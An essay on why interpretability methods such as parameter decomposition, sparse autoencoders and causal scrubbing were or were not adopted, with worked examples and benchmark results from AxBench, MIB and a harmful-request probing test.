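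In one example, the harder test showed that a small, easily read explanation left out much of the computation. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 59%. A search without the adversary found six subcomponents that seemed to explain this prediction. The probability of "her" rose to 90% with only those six, and was 97% with random amounts of the others added back. But when the adversary chose the amounts, it fell below 0.05%. A search that included the adversary kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability then stayed at 44% under attack.

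Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues describe many of VPD's own faults. A longer adversarial search can still break the decomposition. The KL divergence between its predictions and the original model's was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. With random changes, the decomposed model predicted text only as well as the original had after about 27% of its training. The team did not tune the grouping procedure carefully, and it misses groups whose parts act at different positions in the text.

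The evidence that VPD is more useful than other methods is mixed. It needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same accuracy when each method used its standard training objective, but this advantage disappeared when the team matched the objectives. In another test, the team edited one subcomponent by hand to make the model complete every emoticon with a surprised face. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better trade-off between making this change and preserving the model's other predictions, even though the team had chosen a task that suited VPD.

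The announcement of VPD described the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". The VPD report also predicts that parameter decomposition will need further improvement as people try it on larger models and discover new faults. A method can be ready to try and still need revision, so a potential user has reasons both to start now and to wait.

### Was anyone waiting?

The VPD report cites one study that applied SPD to a single layer of GPT-2 small and to a toy transformer, where it found induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue repeated patterns. The report distinguishes this study from its authors' own earlier papers, so people outside the core team probably did it. One study doesn't establish adoption, but there may be other users the report doesn't mention.

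The study also shows the risk of using a method early, because anyone who wants to rely on its GPT-2 result today would have to check it again. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues point out that the study lacked the training objectives they later found crucial, and that no application of SPD had tested its results against an adversary.

If few outside researchers use parameter decomposition, it's plausible but unproven that they are waiting for a better version. APD required too much compute for language models, whether or not anyone expected a successor. Other researchers may not be waiting at all, but may doubt the approach itself. One commenter asked whether it depends on each component affecting only a small share of the text, since the mechanisms that matter most for safety, such as those behind deception, might be active much more often.

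Researchers have also had little time to adopt the method. SPD was the latest version for 11 months, and VPD had been public for only five by October 2026. An outside researcher could easily need longer than that to learn the method, complete a project and publish it.

These explanations predict different behaviour. People who were waiting should start using the method soon after a version they regard as finished appears. If computation was the obstacle, use should rise when someone publishes ready-made decompositions, even if the method stays the same. Neither event should have much effect on people who doubt the approach. Interviews with researchers who read the papers and didn't use the method would be more direct evidence, but they would need to happen soon, before people forget why they held back.

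### Sparse autoencoders spread before they were finished

Researchers took up SAEs before the method was finished. Sharkey, Braun and Beren Millidge described SAEs as a way to separate a network's concepts in an interim report in December 2022. Other work followed in 2023, including Anthropic's study of a one-layer language model. Many of the dictionary items in that study were easy to recognise, such as one that responded to Arabic script and another that responded to DNA sequences.

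The SAEs of 2023 had a fault called shrinkage. Their training objective penalised the total strength of the active dictionary items, which encouraged the SAE to underestimate every one. In the simplest case, an item should have strength *a*, and training chooses the strength *c* that minimises

(*a* − *c*)² + *φc*

where *φ* sets the size of the penalty. The best choice is *c* = *a* − *φ*/2, or zero if that would be negative. With *φ* at 2, an item that should have a strength of 10 gets 9, one that should have 2 gets 1, and one that should have 1 vanishes.

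Three new designs in 2024 dealt with this in different ways:

- Gated SAEs, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in April, make two separate calculations. One decides whether an item is active and the other decides how strongly. The penalty applies only to the first, so it no longer pushes the strengths down.
- TopK SAEs, which OpenAI researchers applied to language models in June, drop the penalty. They keep a fixed number of the strongest items for each input and set the rest to zero.
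- JumpReLU SAEs, another Google DeepMind design, followed in July. Each item has its own threshold, which the SAE learns. Values below it become zero and values above it pass through unchanged. The penalty counts active items and ignores their strength.

Someone who learned to train SAEs at the end of 2023 saw three replacements for the basic design within about seven months. End-to-end training appeared in the same period. If the prospect of a better version were enough to keep people from adopting a method, SAEs would have had few users until at least the second half of 2024.

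One clear difference between the two cases is how much computing and effort the method takes. A student can train a basic SAE on saved activations from one layer. With APD, the user had to store many copies of the whole network and search for settings that worked. In the twelve-month example, a method that is quick to adopt is worth using even if it is certain to be replaced.

Skills and software also carried over between SAE designs. A JumpReLU SAE and the 2023 version both produce a dictionary of items, which a researcher can inspect, label and patch in the same way. The change from APD to SPD was larger, because SPD replaced full components with subcomponents and added new networks to predict importance. The basic idea stayed the same, but much of what an early user had learned about choosing settings no longer applied.

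The two methods differed less in promise. APD offered possible solutions to problems SAE users already knew about. But Anthropic's SAE produced features that a reader could recognise on a web page in seconds, while APD's best results were about toy networks that computed made-up functions, and a reader had to care about the theory to appreciate them.

Anthropic's prestige probably helped SAEs spread. Sharkey and Braun worked on both the 2022 SAE report and all three versions of parameter decomposition, so the originators' reputations cannot explain much of the difference in uptake between the two methods. Researchers rushed to SAEs after Anthropic published its results, but those results were also new evidence that SAEs worked on a language model, so Anthropic's prestige may not be the only reason for the rush.

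SAEs also came at a better time than APD. In 2023 they had no well-established rival for separating the concepts that a network mixes together in its neurons. By 2025, APD had to compete with SAEs and transcoders that people could download. Growing doubts about SAEs might have helped a new method, but they might also have made researchers more cautious about the next ambitious one.

The difference in compute is the best supported of these explanations, because the researchers who developed parameter decomposition reported that APD needs a lot of it. But two cases are too few to separate the causes, since compute, sponsor and timing all differed between them.

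### How waiting can prevent improvement

The arrival of version 2 may depend on whether people use version 1, though the twelve-month example treats it as something the researcher can only predict. Users try a method on models and questions that its authors never considered, and they report what goes wrong. If everyone waits for the faults to disappear, some may never be discovered.

Suppose version 2 has an 80% chance of appearing if others test version 1, but only a 30% chance if nobody does. A researcher who assumes that others will test it expects to save about 68 hours by waiting and 60 by adopting now, so they wait. If everyone reasons this way, nobody tests version 1 and the chance falls to 30%. Waiting then saves each of them only about 34 hours on average, whereas adopting immediately would have saved about 51.

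This trap depends on people mistakenly believing that someone else is testing version 1. Once they realise that nobody is, adopting it becomes the better choice and some of them should start. The trap is harder to escape if version 1 isn't worth using for its own sake. If it saved only 4 hours a month, an early user would lose 2 hours over the year even if version 2 never appeared. Everyone would benefit if someone else tested it, but nobody would want to be the tester. For most outsiders, APD was probably closer to this second case.

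SAEs improved because several groups used them and then fixed their faults. Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which had not produced the 2022 report, developed the 2024 designs. Braun, Bushnaq and Sharkey, by contrast, worked on every version of parameter decomposition. They could find APD's main faults on their own because they had to pay for the computation and tune the settings themselves. They are less likely to notice faults that appear only when someone decomposes a different kind of model or asks a question that doesn't interest them.

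A team can get some feedback even if no one adopts its method. The VPD report thanks Chris Olah for long correspondence about how subcomponents interact, and several others for detailed technical discussions. Experts who read a method closely can find mistakes in its reasoning, but they are less likely to discover that training fails on a particular model.

Authors can also reduce the computation a first trial takes. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues suggest decomposing a model only for a narrow set of inputs, which might take much less but would not find all the model's subcomponents. A researcher interested only in how a model closes brackets, for example, could test the method without decomposing everything else the model does.

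## Causal scrubbing, a strict test that few took up

Researchers may also avoid a method because it gives them unwelcome results. This seems to have happened to causal scrubbing, which scores an explanation of how a network works and often shows that the explanation is incomplete. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the method in a December 2022 forum post, *Causal Scrubbing*.

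At the time, each team that explained part of a network also devised its own experiments to check the explanation. Readers had to understand both the network and the explanation to judge whether those experiments were good enough. Redwood wanted a standard procedure for scoring any precise explanation.

### How the test works

1. The researcher writes the explanation as a graph. Each node is something the network supposedly computes, and the arrows show which results feed into which others.
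2. The researcher matches each node to a part of the network. Any part without a node is assumed to be irrelevant to the behaviour.
3. A program runs the network on an input but swaps in activations from other inputs. For a part with a node, the other input must give that node the same value. For a part without one, any input will do. The program works backwards from the output and makes every replacement the explanation allows, all in the same run.
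4. The program repeats this for many inputs and compares the average loss, a measure of error, with the original network's.

In an example adapted from Redwood's post, a network receives three numbers from 0 to 7 and should answer yes if the first or second is greater than 3. According to the explanation, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D answers yes if either check succeeds. Part C also feeds into D but is irrelevant.

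Suppose the input is (5, 6, 7), whose right answer is yes. The program first picks another input with the same answer, such as (7, 0, 4). Because 7 is greater than 3, the program can take A's activation from any input whose first number is also greater than 3, such as (6, 1, 2). Because 0 is not greater than 3, B's activation can come from any input whose second number also isn't, such as (2, 3, 5). C's activation can come from any input. D then receives a successful check from A and a failed one from B, and still answers yes. The full procedure also replaces the second and third numbers that feed into A, because only the first should matter there.

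Now suppose someone claims that only the first number matters. The program may then take B's activation from any input. This doesn't change the answer when the first number is greater than 3. In the other half of cases the answer depends on the second number, and a random replacement makes it wrong half the time. So the network goes from making no errors to making them on 1/4 of inputs.

To put this on a scale, Redwood compares it with the error from pairing the network's answers with the labels of random other inputs. Three quarters of answers are yes, so a random pair disagrees 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8 of the time. The share of performance recovered is

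(random error − scrubbed error) / (random error − original error) = (3/8 − 1/4) / (3/8 − 0) = 33%

This share can fall below zero or exceed 100%, and the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* says it is useful for comparison but means little as a fraction. The appendix also explains that Redwood replaces activations with ones from other inputs, rather than with zero or their average, because either of those could give later parts of the network values they never normally receive. That might change the result for reasons unrelated to the explanation being tested.

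### What happened to the standard account of induction heads

In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood's team tested a well-known explanation on a small language model with two layers of eight attention heads each. Suppose a text mentions "Dursley", which the model reads as the tokens " D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches "Mrs. Durs". According to the explanation, a head in the first layer marks "ley" as the token that came after "urs". When the model reaches the second "urs", an induction head in the second layer finds the token with that mark and copies it, so the model predicts "ley".

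The team measured loss on text where this kind of copying was likely to help. The loss was 0.160 normally and 0.213 when the two induction heads received an unrelated text. The scores in this study are shares of that 0.053 gap, so they are not on the same scale as the 33% above.

The standard account makes three claims about where an induction head gets its information. The head gets what it copies directly from the earlier token, what it matches against only from the first-layer head that looks one token back, and what it searches for directly from the current token. Tested separately, these claims recovered 90%, 79% and 51% of the gap, respectively. Tested together, they recovered only 35%, leaving the loss at about 0.194. The team then revised the explanation several times.

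| Version | What changed | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | 35% |
| 1 | Includes the average effect of all first-layer heads | 62% |
| 2 | Lets the heads match on the last three tokens, not just one | 76% |
| 3 | Leaves four first-layer heads untouched by the scrubbing | 91% |
| 4 | Returns to version 2, but treats three of those heads as if they looked only at the current token | 86% |
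| 5 | Adds a rule for places where the fourth head tends not to look one token back, such as after quotation marks | 89% |

Redwood's main post reports scores of 35% for the original explanation and 86% for version 4. Version 3 scored higher, but the team preferred version 4 because version 3 exempts four heads from the test without explaining what they do. Researchers can always raise an explanation's score by making it less specific, so a score means little unless readers also know how specific the explanation was.

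Redwood's team described the experiment to some of the researchers who had published the standard account and asked them to guess the result, and their guesses were roughly in line with the 35%. They apparently already knew that their account was a simplification. Causal scrubbing showed how much it left out and helped Redwood's team find some of what was missing.

Redwood also tested its own explanation of a small network that checks whether a string of brackets is balanced. Partial versions of the explanation recovered 88% and 84% of the network's performance, and the full version recovered 72%. But in the full test the scrubbed network's loss was 1.22, while a model that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of balance, the true overall rate, would have had a loss of 0.573. The network was normally so confident that its mistakes added a lot to the loss. The team still considered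 the explanation meaningful, but few readers would guess from a score of 72% that the scrubbed network did worse than a model that ignores its input.

### False explanations that pass

Low scores would not matter much if the test were unsound. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, published in March 2023, checked it on small artificial programs whose workings were already known. Causal scrubbing worked well on one that added four digits in a particular order. The researchers tried 24 explanations with the digits in different orders. The correct one had an error of 0, and the error grew as the explanations got more of the computation wrong.

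It failed when errors cancelled out. Another program added up a list of numbers but always gave a total that was 2 too high. The last number in the list was either 1 or −1, and a false explanation claimed that it was irrelevant. Causal scrubbing therefore replaced it with the last number from a random list:

- In half of cases the replacement was the same number, so the error stayed at 2.
- In a quarter of cases −1 replaced 1. This lowered the total by 2, so the error fell to 0.
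- In a quarter of cases 1 replaced −1, and the error rose to 4.

The average error was still 2, so the false explanation got a perfect score. The post also gives a simpler example. The right answer is whether two bits differ, the program returns the first bit, and the false explanation is that it returns the second. This example is less convincing because the program does no better than random labels and the usual score becomes zero divided by zero.

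This kind of cancellation requires a program that makes mistakes. If its error were zero, no replacement could reduce it to offset the damage. Language models never predict text perfectly, so cancellation could happen in them, although the post makes no claim about how often it does.

Causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish between explanations that imply the same replacements. If a researcher claims only that one part of a network sorts a list, the test cannot show which sorting procedure the network uses. One commenter pointed out that this limit depends on how much the researcher claims. An explanation that set out the steps of one procedure would fail if the network used another. The problem is harder when two properties always occur together in the test data, as Redwood had acknowledged from the start. If every French sentence in the data has an accented letter, causal scrubbing can't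 distinguish a detector of French from a detector of accented letters.

One of the method's developers replied to the criticism by describing causal scrubbing as a way to calculate a strong prediction from an explanation. If the explanation is true, making all the replacements it allows should leave average performance unchanged. A false explanation can also make a true prediction, so passing does not prove an explanation true. The developer regretted that Redwood had presented the method as a test of explanations, but disagreed that it was too strict, arguing that anyone who claims a network has a certain structure should expect the prediction to hold. The developer was still unsure how bad a middling score was.

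The *Practical Pitfalls* post recommends judging explanations by the loss on individual inputs rather than the average, and Redwood's researchers had also begun to look at individual losses. This would expose the cancellation, but the appendix describes a drawback. Some of what a network does is noise, and an explanation of why it performs well should not have to predict the noise on every input. The developer also suggested choosing the most damaging replacements an explanation allows instead of random ones. The critics agreed that this would deal with their main examples, but thought it might give less information about how wrong an explanation was.

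These faults all make causal scrubbing too lenient, so they give no reason to dismiss a low score. One possible reason is that the bracket test combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run, and a network might fail on such a mixture because nothing like it occurs in practice. The appendix accepts that the mixture should keep some of the normal relationships between activations, but leaves open which ones matter. Strictly, an explanation that allows the mixture implies that the mixture shouldn't harm the network's performance. But a researcher who never meant to claim that much may feel the test is unfair.

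### Reasons people gave for not using it

No survey appears to have asked researchers why they don't use causal scrubbing, so the evidence comes from people who developed it or discussed it online. The fullest account is a retrospective by Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers, in the comments on Redwood's post. He wrote it in or after December 2023, since he refers readers to a dialogue from that month in which he took part, published by ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) as *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*

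Shlegeris wrote that there had been little follow-up and suggested three main reasons. The method was "moderately annoying" to implement. It made people's explanations look bad, so they had little incentive to get it working. And interpretability researchers were not very focused on checking whether their explanations were faithful to what the network really does. He admitted that Redwood had not persuaded many people that a low score showed an important failure.

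He thought the scores looked bad because the explanations were bad. He cited the induction result and a test of another well-known circuit, which GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like Nanda's example about John, Mary and the bag. Variengien, who had helped discover that circuit, ran the test at Redwood, and Shlegeris called the results mediocre.

A commenter on the retrospective agreed that consistently low scores partly explained the lack of adoption, but listed several uses. The commenter had written a version of causal scrubbing and used it on toy networks that do modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock), where the existing explanation held up quite well. Two other people had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to Stephen Casper's interpretability puzzles. All these networks were very small.

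Causal scrubbing could also be slow. According to a reply to a reader's question, the time it takes grows exponentially with the size of the explanation in the worst case, because the program treats every route through the graph separately. If an explanation has 20 steps in a row and information can pass either through or around each one, there are 2²⁰ routes, or about a million. Redwood had tried several times to fix this. A co-creator of ACDC, an algorithm that searches for the connections a behaviour depends on, also called causal scrubbing slow because of the number of routes. Simple explanations are quick to test, so the slowness mainly affects researchers who try to be specific.

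The developers' own confidence also declined. A few months later, one of them wrote that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret the scores. A score of 20% or 50% might mean that an explanation was basically wrong, or mostly right but missing various minor factors. A score of 95% would have been reassuring, but the explanations they tested scored much lower.

By the time of his retrospective, Shlegeris doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy, or that interpretability research would be able to, so measuring faithfulness no longer seemed very important to him. Redwood had stopped working on interpretability a few months after the announcement, partly because of what causal scrubbing had shown, and he was glad it had stopped. He still considered the score the most reasonable measure of its kind "by a pretty large margin".

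### Why activation patching was easier to take up

Like activation patching, causal scrubbing replaces activations with their values on other inputs. The experiments in Redwood's induction study were roughly equivalent to patching everything the team considered unimportant. The researchers didn't write out their explanations as formal graphs there, because they found the graphs cumbersome.

A researcher can start activation patching with two prompts and no explanation. Patching a single attention head shows whether it affects the answer, and any clear effect is a finding. The researcher doesn't have to explain what the head computes or account for the rest of the network. Causal scrubbing, by contrast, needs a dataset and an explanation detailed enough to show which inputs are interchangeable at each step. Leaving something out of the explanation also counts as claiming that it doesn't matter.

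Activation patching results are easier to report than causal scrubbing results. With patching, "Head 9 moves the answer from Rome to Paris" is a positive result even if 20 other heads matter too. In causal scrubbing, leaving out those 20 heads would lower the score. A researcher who patches one component at a time may never learn how incomplete the resulting explanation is, so the popularity of activation patching is no evidence that it produces more complete explanations.

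### Did strictness put people off?

In the adoption inequality, *g* can be negative for a researcher who runs a strict test. An explanation that looks convincing in a series of patching experiments may be harder to publish once it has a score of 35%. Strictness would deter researchers less if reviewers expected a score from everyone, because a missing score would then look worse than a low one.

The known uses fit this account, since they include an explanation that scored well. People may have run causal scrubbing on other explanations, got poor scores and left the results out of their papers. But small networks are also faster to test and easier to explain completely, so the known uses could look the same even if nobody minded a low score.

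Missing software was probably a smaller obstacle. There was no public code at first, and one developer advised people to write their own because Redwood's would probably be more trouble than it was worth. One reader wrote a limited version over a weekend. Redwood later released its code and some of its training material, but *Practical Pitfalls* still thanks Redwood for access to its implementation and for computing resources. By then Redwood, the method's main advocate, was also leaving the field. Even a lenient method might have struggled without a maintained library or an active sponsor.

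Shlegeris and the person who replied to him both thought that poor scores discouraged researchers from using causal scrubbing. This is plausible, but neither offered evidence from people who had considered the method and rejected it. Uninformative scores may have discouraged researchers as much as low ones, because a strict test is easier to accept if failing it shows what to fix. Redwood's team did use causal scrubbing to find what to fix in its explanation in the induction study, but this took skill and several rounds of work, and the final score still didn't show whether the explanation was good enough for any particular purpose.

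### Influence without users

The ideas behind causal scrubbing have been used more widely than the method itself. The ACDC researcher wrote that causal scrubbing had inspired that algorithm. ACDC starts from a behaviour and searches for the connections responsible, so researchers can use it without already having an explanation to test. It also produces a circuit, whereas causal scrubbing might produce only a disappointing score.

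Redwood's original post also proposed having an adversary look for whatever an explanation left out. VPD, the 2026 version of parameter decomposition, uses an adversary to test which parts of a network are unimportant, though the similarity doesn't prove that Redwood's proposal led to VPD. This strict test is part of how VPD trains a decomposition, so anyone who uses VPD runs it automatically.

Shlegeris thought the negative results themselves had little influence on other researchers. The clearest effect was on Redwood, which gave up interpretability. He now advises people who study models' internals to judge their methods by performance on practical tasks.

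## Whether a method beats simpler alternatives

To judge a method by a practical task, a researcher needs the task, a simpler method for comparison, and a score that other people will accept. When researchers each set these up on their own, they repeat one another's work, and readers can't tell how hard they tried to make the losing method work. A shared test, or benchmark, fixes the data and the scoring in advance.

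A benchmark helps researchers estimate *p* and *g* in the adoption inequality before they spend time on a method. Suppose 100 researchers would each need 10 hours to compare a new method with their current one. If one team makes a careful public comparison in 200 hours and the others trust it, the field saves 800 hours. The score also affects how easily researchers can justify the method to reviewers, so a benchmark can speed up or slow the method's spread depending on the result.

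Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability lacks a clear, agreed standard of success. Elsewhere in machine learning, a new method has to show gains on established benchmarks, which have moved over time from toy problems, such as reading handwritten digits, to realistic ones. When interpretability researchers do compare methods, they often include only other interpretability methods, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve". They want the comparisons to include prompting and fine-tuning (further training on examples), which need no knowledge of a model's internals.

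Several teams tried to supply such tests in 2025, and the results were mostly bad for SAEs.

### Google DeepMind's test of SAEs

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published one of these tests in a forum post. In the comments, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, argued about it with Sam Marks, whose group had built circuits from SAE features in 2024.

The team had invested heavily in SAEs without a good way to tell how well they worked, because nobody knows which concepts a language model contains. It looked for a task that people outside interpretability cared about, that had an objective score, and on which SAEs might have an advantage. It chose detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into complying.

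The team trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks not seen in training. It also added instructions that made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, such as asking the model only to put the text in capitals. An ordinary probe could use all the activations at one layer of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, while the SAE probes could use a single dictionary item or a set of up to 50.

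The team expected the SAE probes to work better on unfamiliar prompts because a probe limited to a few concepts should detect danger or violence, while an ordinary probe could learn accidental patterns in the training data.

Instead, the ordinary probe carried over better, scoring above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. This score is the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. Single SAE items did worse. Probes with five or more items were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but carried over less well to unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations helped, but not enough to match the ordinary probe. Some of the relevant information was missing from the SAEs, since a probe trained on their reconstructions of the activations did slightly worse than one trained on the original activations.

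SAEs did help the team find a fault in its data. One of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless set contained questions. It removed this and similar clues before the final comparison, which probably favoured the ordinary probe, since it might otherwise have learned to rely on them. However, Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar clues without SAEs, by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

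After this project the team made SAE research a lower priority, though it said the probing result alone would not have been enough to justify this. Other groups had also reported poor results using SAEs for steering and for removing knowledge from a model, and the few clear successes seemed to be on niche tasks. The team still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, but thought the field had probably invested too much in them.

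### Which tasks are fair

Marks thought the experiment tested a different claim, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not do better in such a comparison, so a poor result is weak evidence about SAEs in particular. The DeepMind team partly agreed, saying that in hindsight it was unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat an ordinary probe on unfamiliar data.

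Marks preferred tests in which a person uses their understanding of the items. His example was a classifier that predicts someone's profession from a short biography, trained on data in which profession and gender always go together. His group inspected the SAE items that the classifier relied on and removed the ones about gender, which made the classifier depend less on gender. The group did this without labelled examples that separate gender from profession, which an ordinary probe for gender would need.

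Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought, and became less confident that his method would work on harder ones. He still thought it addressed a problem that almost no other technique could. A commenter doubted that the problem would arise often in practice, since people could use the effort they now spend on interpretability to collect better data.

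Nanda replied that SAEs should help with tasks people care about, and that detecting harmful intent is one of them. He would have been happy if they had come a close second, but the gap was large enough to suggest to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. He agreed that the choice of tasks could be much better and asked for suggestions.

Anyone with labelled examples of harmful requests has good reason to use an ordinary probe, whichever position is right about what the experiment shows about SAEs. The result is much less useful to a researcher who has no such labels or doesn't yet know what to look for.

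### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of methods on detecting whether a text contains a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and on steering a model to bring that concept into its answers. It used two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and took 500 concepts for each setting from Neuronpedia's labels for the first Gemma Scope SAEs.

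A language model wrote the training examples and judged the steered answers. It gave each answer 0 to 2 points on each of three criteria, which were including the concept, following the instruction, and reading fluently. Wu and colleagues combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, in which a low score counts more than it would in an ordinary average. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. An answer that never mentions the concept gets 0 overall, even if it is fluent.

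The table gives average scores for some of the methods. The detection score works like the one in Google DeepMind's test, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a new method from Wu and colleagues | 0.543 | 0.938 |
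| Difference in means: average activations with the concept minus those without | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE item with the matching Neuronpedia label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE item chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

No method on AxBench was best at both detection and steering. Ordinary probes were among the best detectors but almost useless for steering. A researcher who knew only that probes did well on AxBench could easily choose one to steer a model.

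The SAEs detected concepts poorly in large part because of their labels. Neuronpedia's labels are generated automatically and often describe individual words rather than broader ideas. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used training examples to pick the best SAE feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words did almost as well, so many of the test concepts must have been easy to recognise from vocabulary alone. Choosing features that were better at detection also did not improve steering.

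Prompting also had an advantage, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That makes it a hard baseline for steering methods to beat, but it is also what someone who wants to change a model's behaviour would try first. Interpretability methods would be more attractive where prompting fails, for example if a user can talk the model out of its instructions, but AxBench did not test such cases.

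In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen offered what they called a partial rebuttal. They thought AxBench had underrated SAEs because of poor labels, so they matched SAE items to the tags people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. An item active mostly in posts tagged "baseball", for example, received that label. They used eleven forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and kept at most the 50 best matches from each.

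With these items and labels, SAEs scored far higher than in the original AxBench results. On several forums they roughly matched the LoRA score Wu and colleagues reported, though they still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen did most of the tuning on one layer of the model, and the improvement also appeared at a second layer they had held out.

However, the comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks. Jørgensen and Hansen didn't run LoRA on their new concepts, so its score came from a different set. They also kept only the concepts that matched an SAE item well, and one filter favoured items that seemed likely to be good for steering. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts too, perhaps because the labels were simpler, and LoRA might have done the same. Their results show that SAEs can steer well on concepts the dictionary represents clearly, but not that SAEs would match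 LoRA on concepts a user chooses in advance.

Jørgensen and Hansen described steering with SAEs as controlled damage to a model, and thought it more useful for checking what an item represents than for running a product. This use is narrower than many people had hoped for, but a researcher who wants to check labels could still adopt SAEs even though prompting steers models better.

### MIB

AxBench tested how well methods control or monitor a model. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) instead aims to test how well methods find the parts of a network responsible for its behaviour. It has one track for circuits and another for individual variables, such as the digit carried in addition.

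In the circuit track, a method ranks the connections in a network by their importance to a task. The test keeps the highest-ranked connections, patches all the others with activations from a different input, and measures how much of the original behaviour survives:

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

Here *m* is how strongly the network prefers one answer over another. *N* is the whole network, *C* is the network with only the circuit left intact, and ∅ is the network with every connection patched. If *m* is 4 for *N*, 2 for *C* and −4 for ∅, then *f* = (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75, so the circuit recovers three quarters of the behaviour.

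Mueller and colleagues repeated this for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and measured the area between the resulting curve and a perfect score of 1, so lower is better. On the task of completing sentences like the one about John and Mary, random rankings scored between 0.69 and 0.75 on the four language models tested. Attribution patching, applied to connections, scored between 0.01 and 0.16. A refinement that repeats the approximation at several points between the two inputs scored between 0.00 and 0.04. It was the best method overall, though plain attribution patching did slightly better on the hardest science questions.

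Exact activation patching scored 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.49 on a model from the Qwen family. It was so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, which may explain part of the poor score. Measuring connections one at a time also doesn't show what happens when many change together. Before this test, a user of attribution patching might reasonably have assumed that the exact calculation's only drawback was its slowness.

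This track also uses a strict test in a way researchers may accept more readily than causal scrubbing. Both replace whatever an explanation leaves out, but MIB compares methods with one another over a range of circuit sizes. A researcher can report that a new method lowered the score from 0.16 to 0.03 even if nobody has a complete explanation of the network.

The variable track starts with a guess about how a network solves a problem, such as that it adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one. If a researcher has found the activations that hold the carried digit, replacing them with their values from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is how often the network gives the predicted answer.

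Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions in the activations for the variable being tested, did best overall. In one test, the variable was the position of the right answer in a simple multiple-choice question. Averaged over the layers of a Gemma model, DAS scored 79%, a selection of individual neurons scored 56%, and a selection of SAE features scored 48%. When the variable was the carried digit, all three methods scored 31% to 33% on the same model, which is about chance level.

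DAS can fit its directions to the variable, whereas an SAE's dictionary exists before anyone chooses what to look for. Comparing SAE items with neurons is fairer, because Mueller and colleagues selected from both with the same procedure. They concluded that SAE items were no better than neurons, which is a serious result for SAEs because researchers developed them to improve on single neurons.

People who had helped develop the leading methods also helped write the MIB benchmark. Geiger had introduced DAS, and two of his MIB coauthors had worked on the refined version of attribution patching. Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench and ReFT-r1 in the same paper. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field and doesn't mean they rigged the tests, but people naturally choose tasks they have thought about most. MIB has public leaderboards and a hidden test set, so others can try to beat the original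 results.

Nobody seems to have counted how many researchers changed methods because of AxBench or MIB. Google DeepMind listed the AxBench result among its reasons for doing less SAE research. This is clearer evidence of influence than exists for most methods papers, but it comes from only one team.

### Tests that cannot tell good from bad

Two papers in 2026 questioned the tests themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built deliberately poor SAEs by restricting either the directions of their dictionary items or the items' activation patterns to random values. On a good test, these should score much lower than fully trained SAEs.

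The poor versions scored about as well as fully trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on a probing test, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that high scores on these tests are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful concepts. The result doesn't prove that trained SAEs have learned nothing, because the tests may be too insensitive to detect a difference. But anyone who had adopted SAEs because of high scores on such tests had less evidence than they thought.

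Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the set of tests on which Karvonen had found mixed results for end-to-end training. Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random numbers used in the test. One test, targeted probe perturbation, measures whether removing a few items damages one probe and spares others. In one version of it, the average score was 0.094, and two SAEs' scores would have to differ by about 0.083 for a single run of each to distinguish them reliably.

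Chanin next found that scores from targeted probe perturbation and another test, spurious correlation removal, fell during SAE training when the tests removed 500 items, which would imply that SAEs get worse as they learn. Chanin also trained SAEs on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features, which made it possible to check how many features each SAE had found. When spurious correlation removal took out many items, SAEs that had recovered the features better tended to get lower scores. Chanin recommended that researchers stop using both tests to evaluate SAEs.

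One common type of SAE did worse on spurious correlation removal after Karvonen's end-to-end fine-tuning. Because this kind of test is unreliable, the result is weaker evidence against end-to-end training than it seemed in 2025, though it isn't evidence in favour either.

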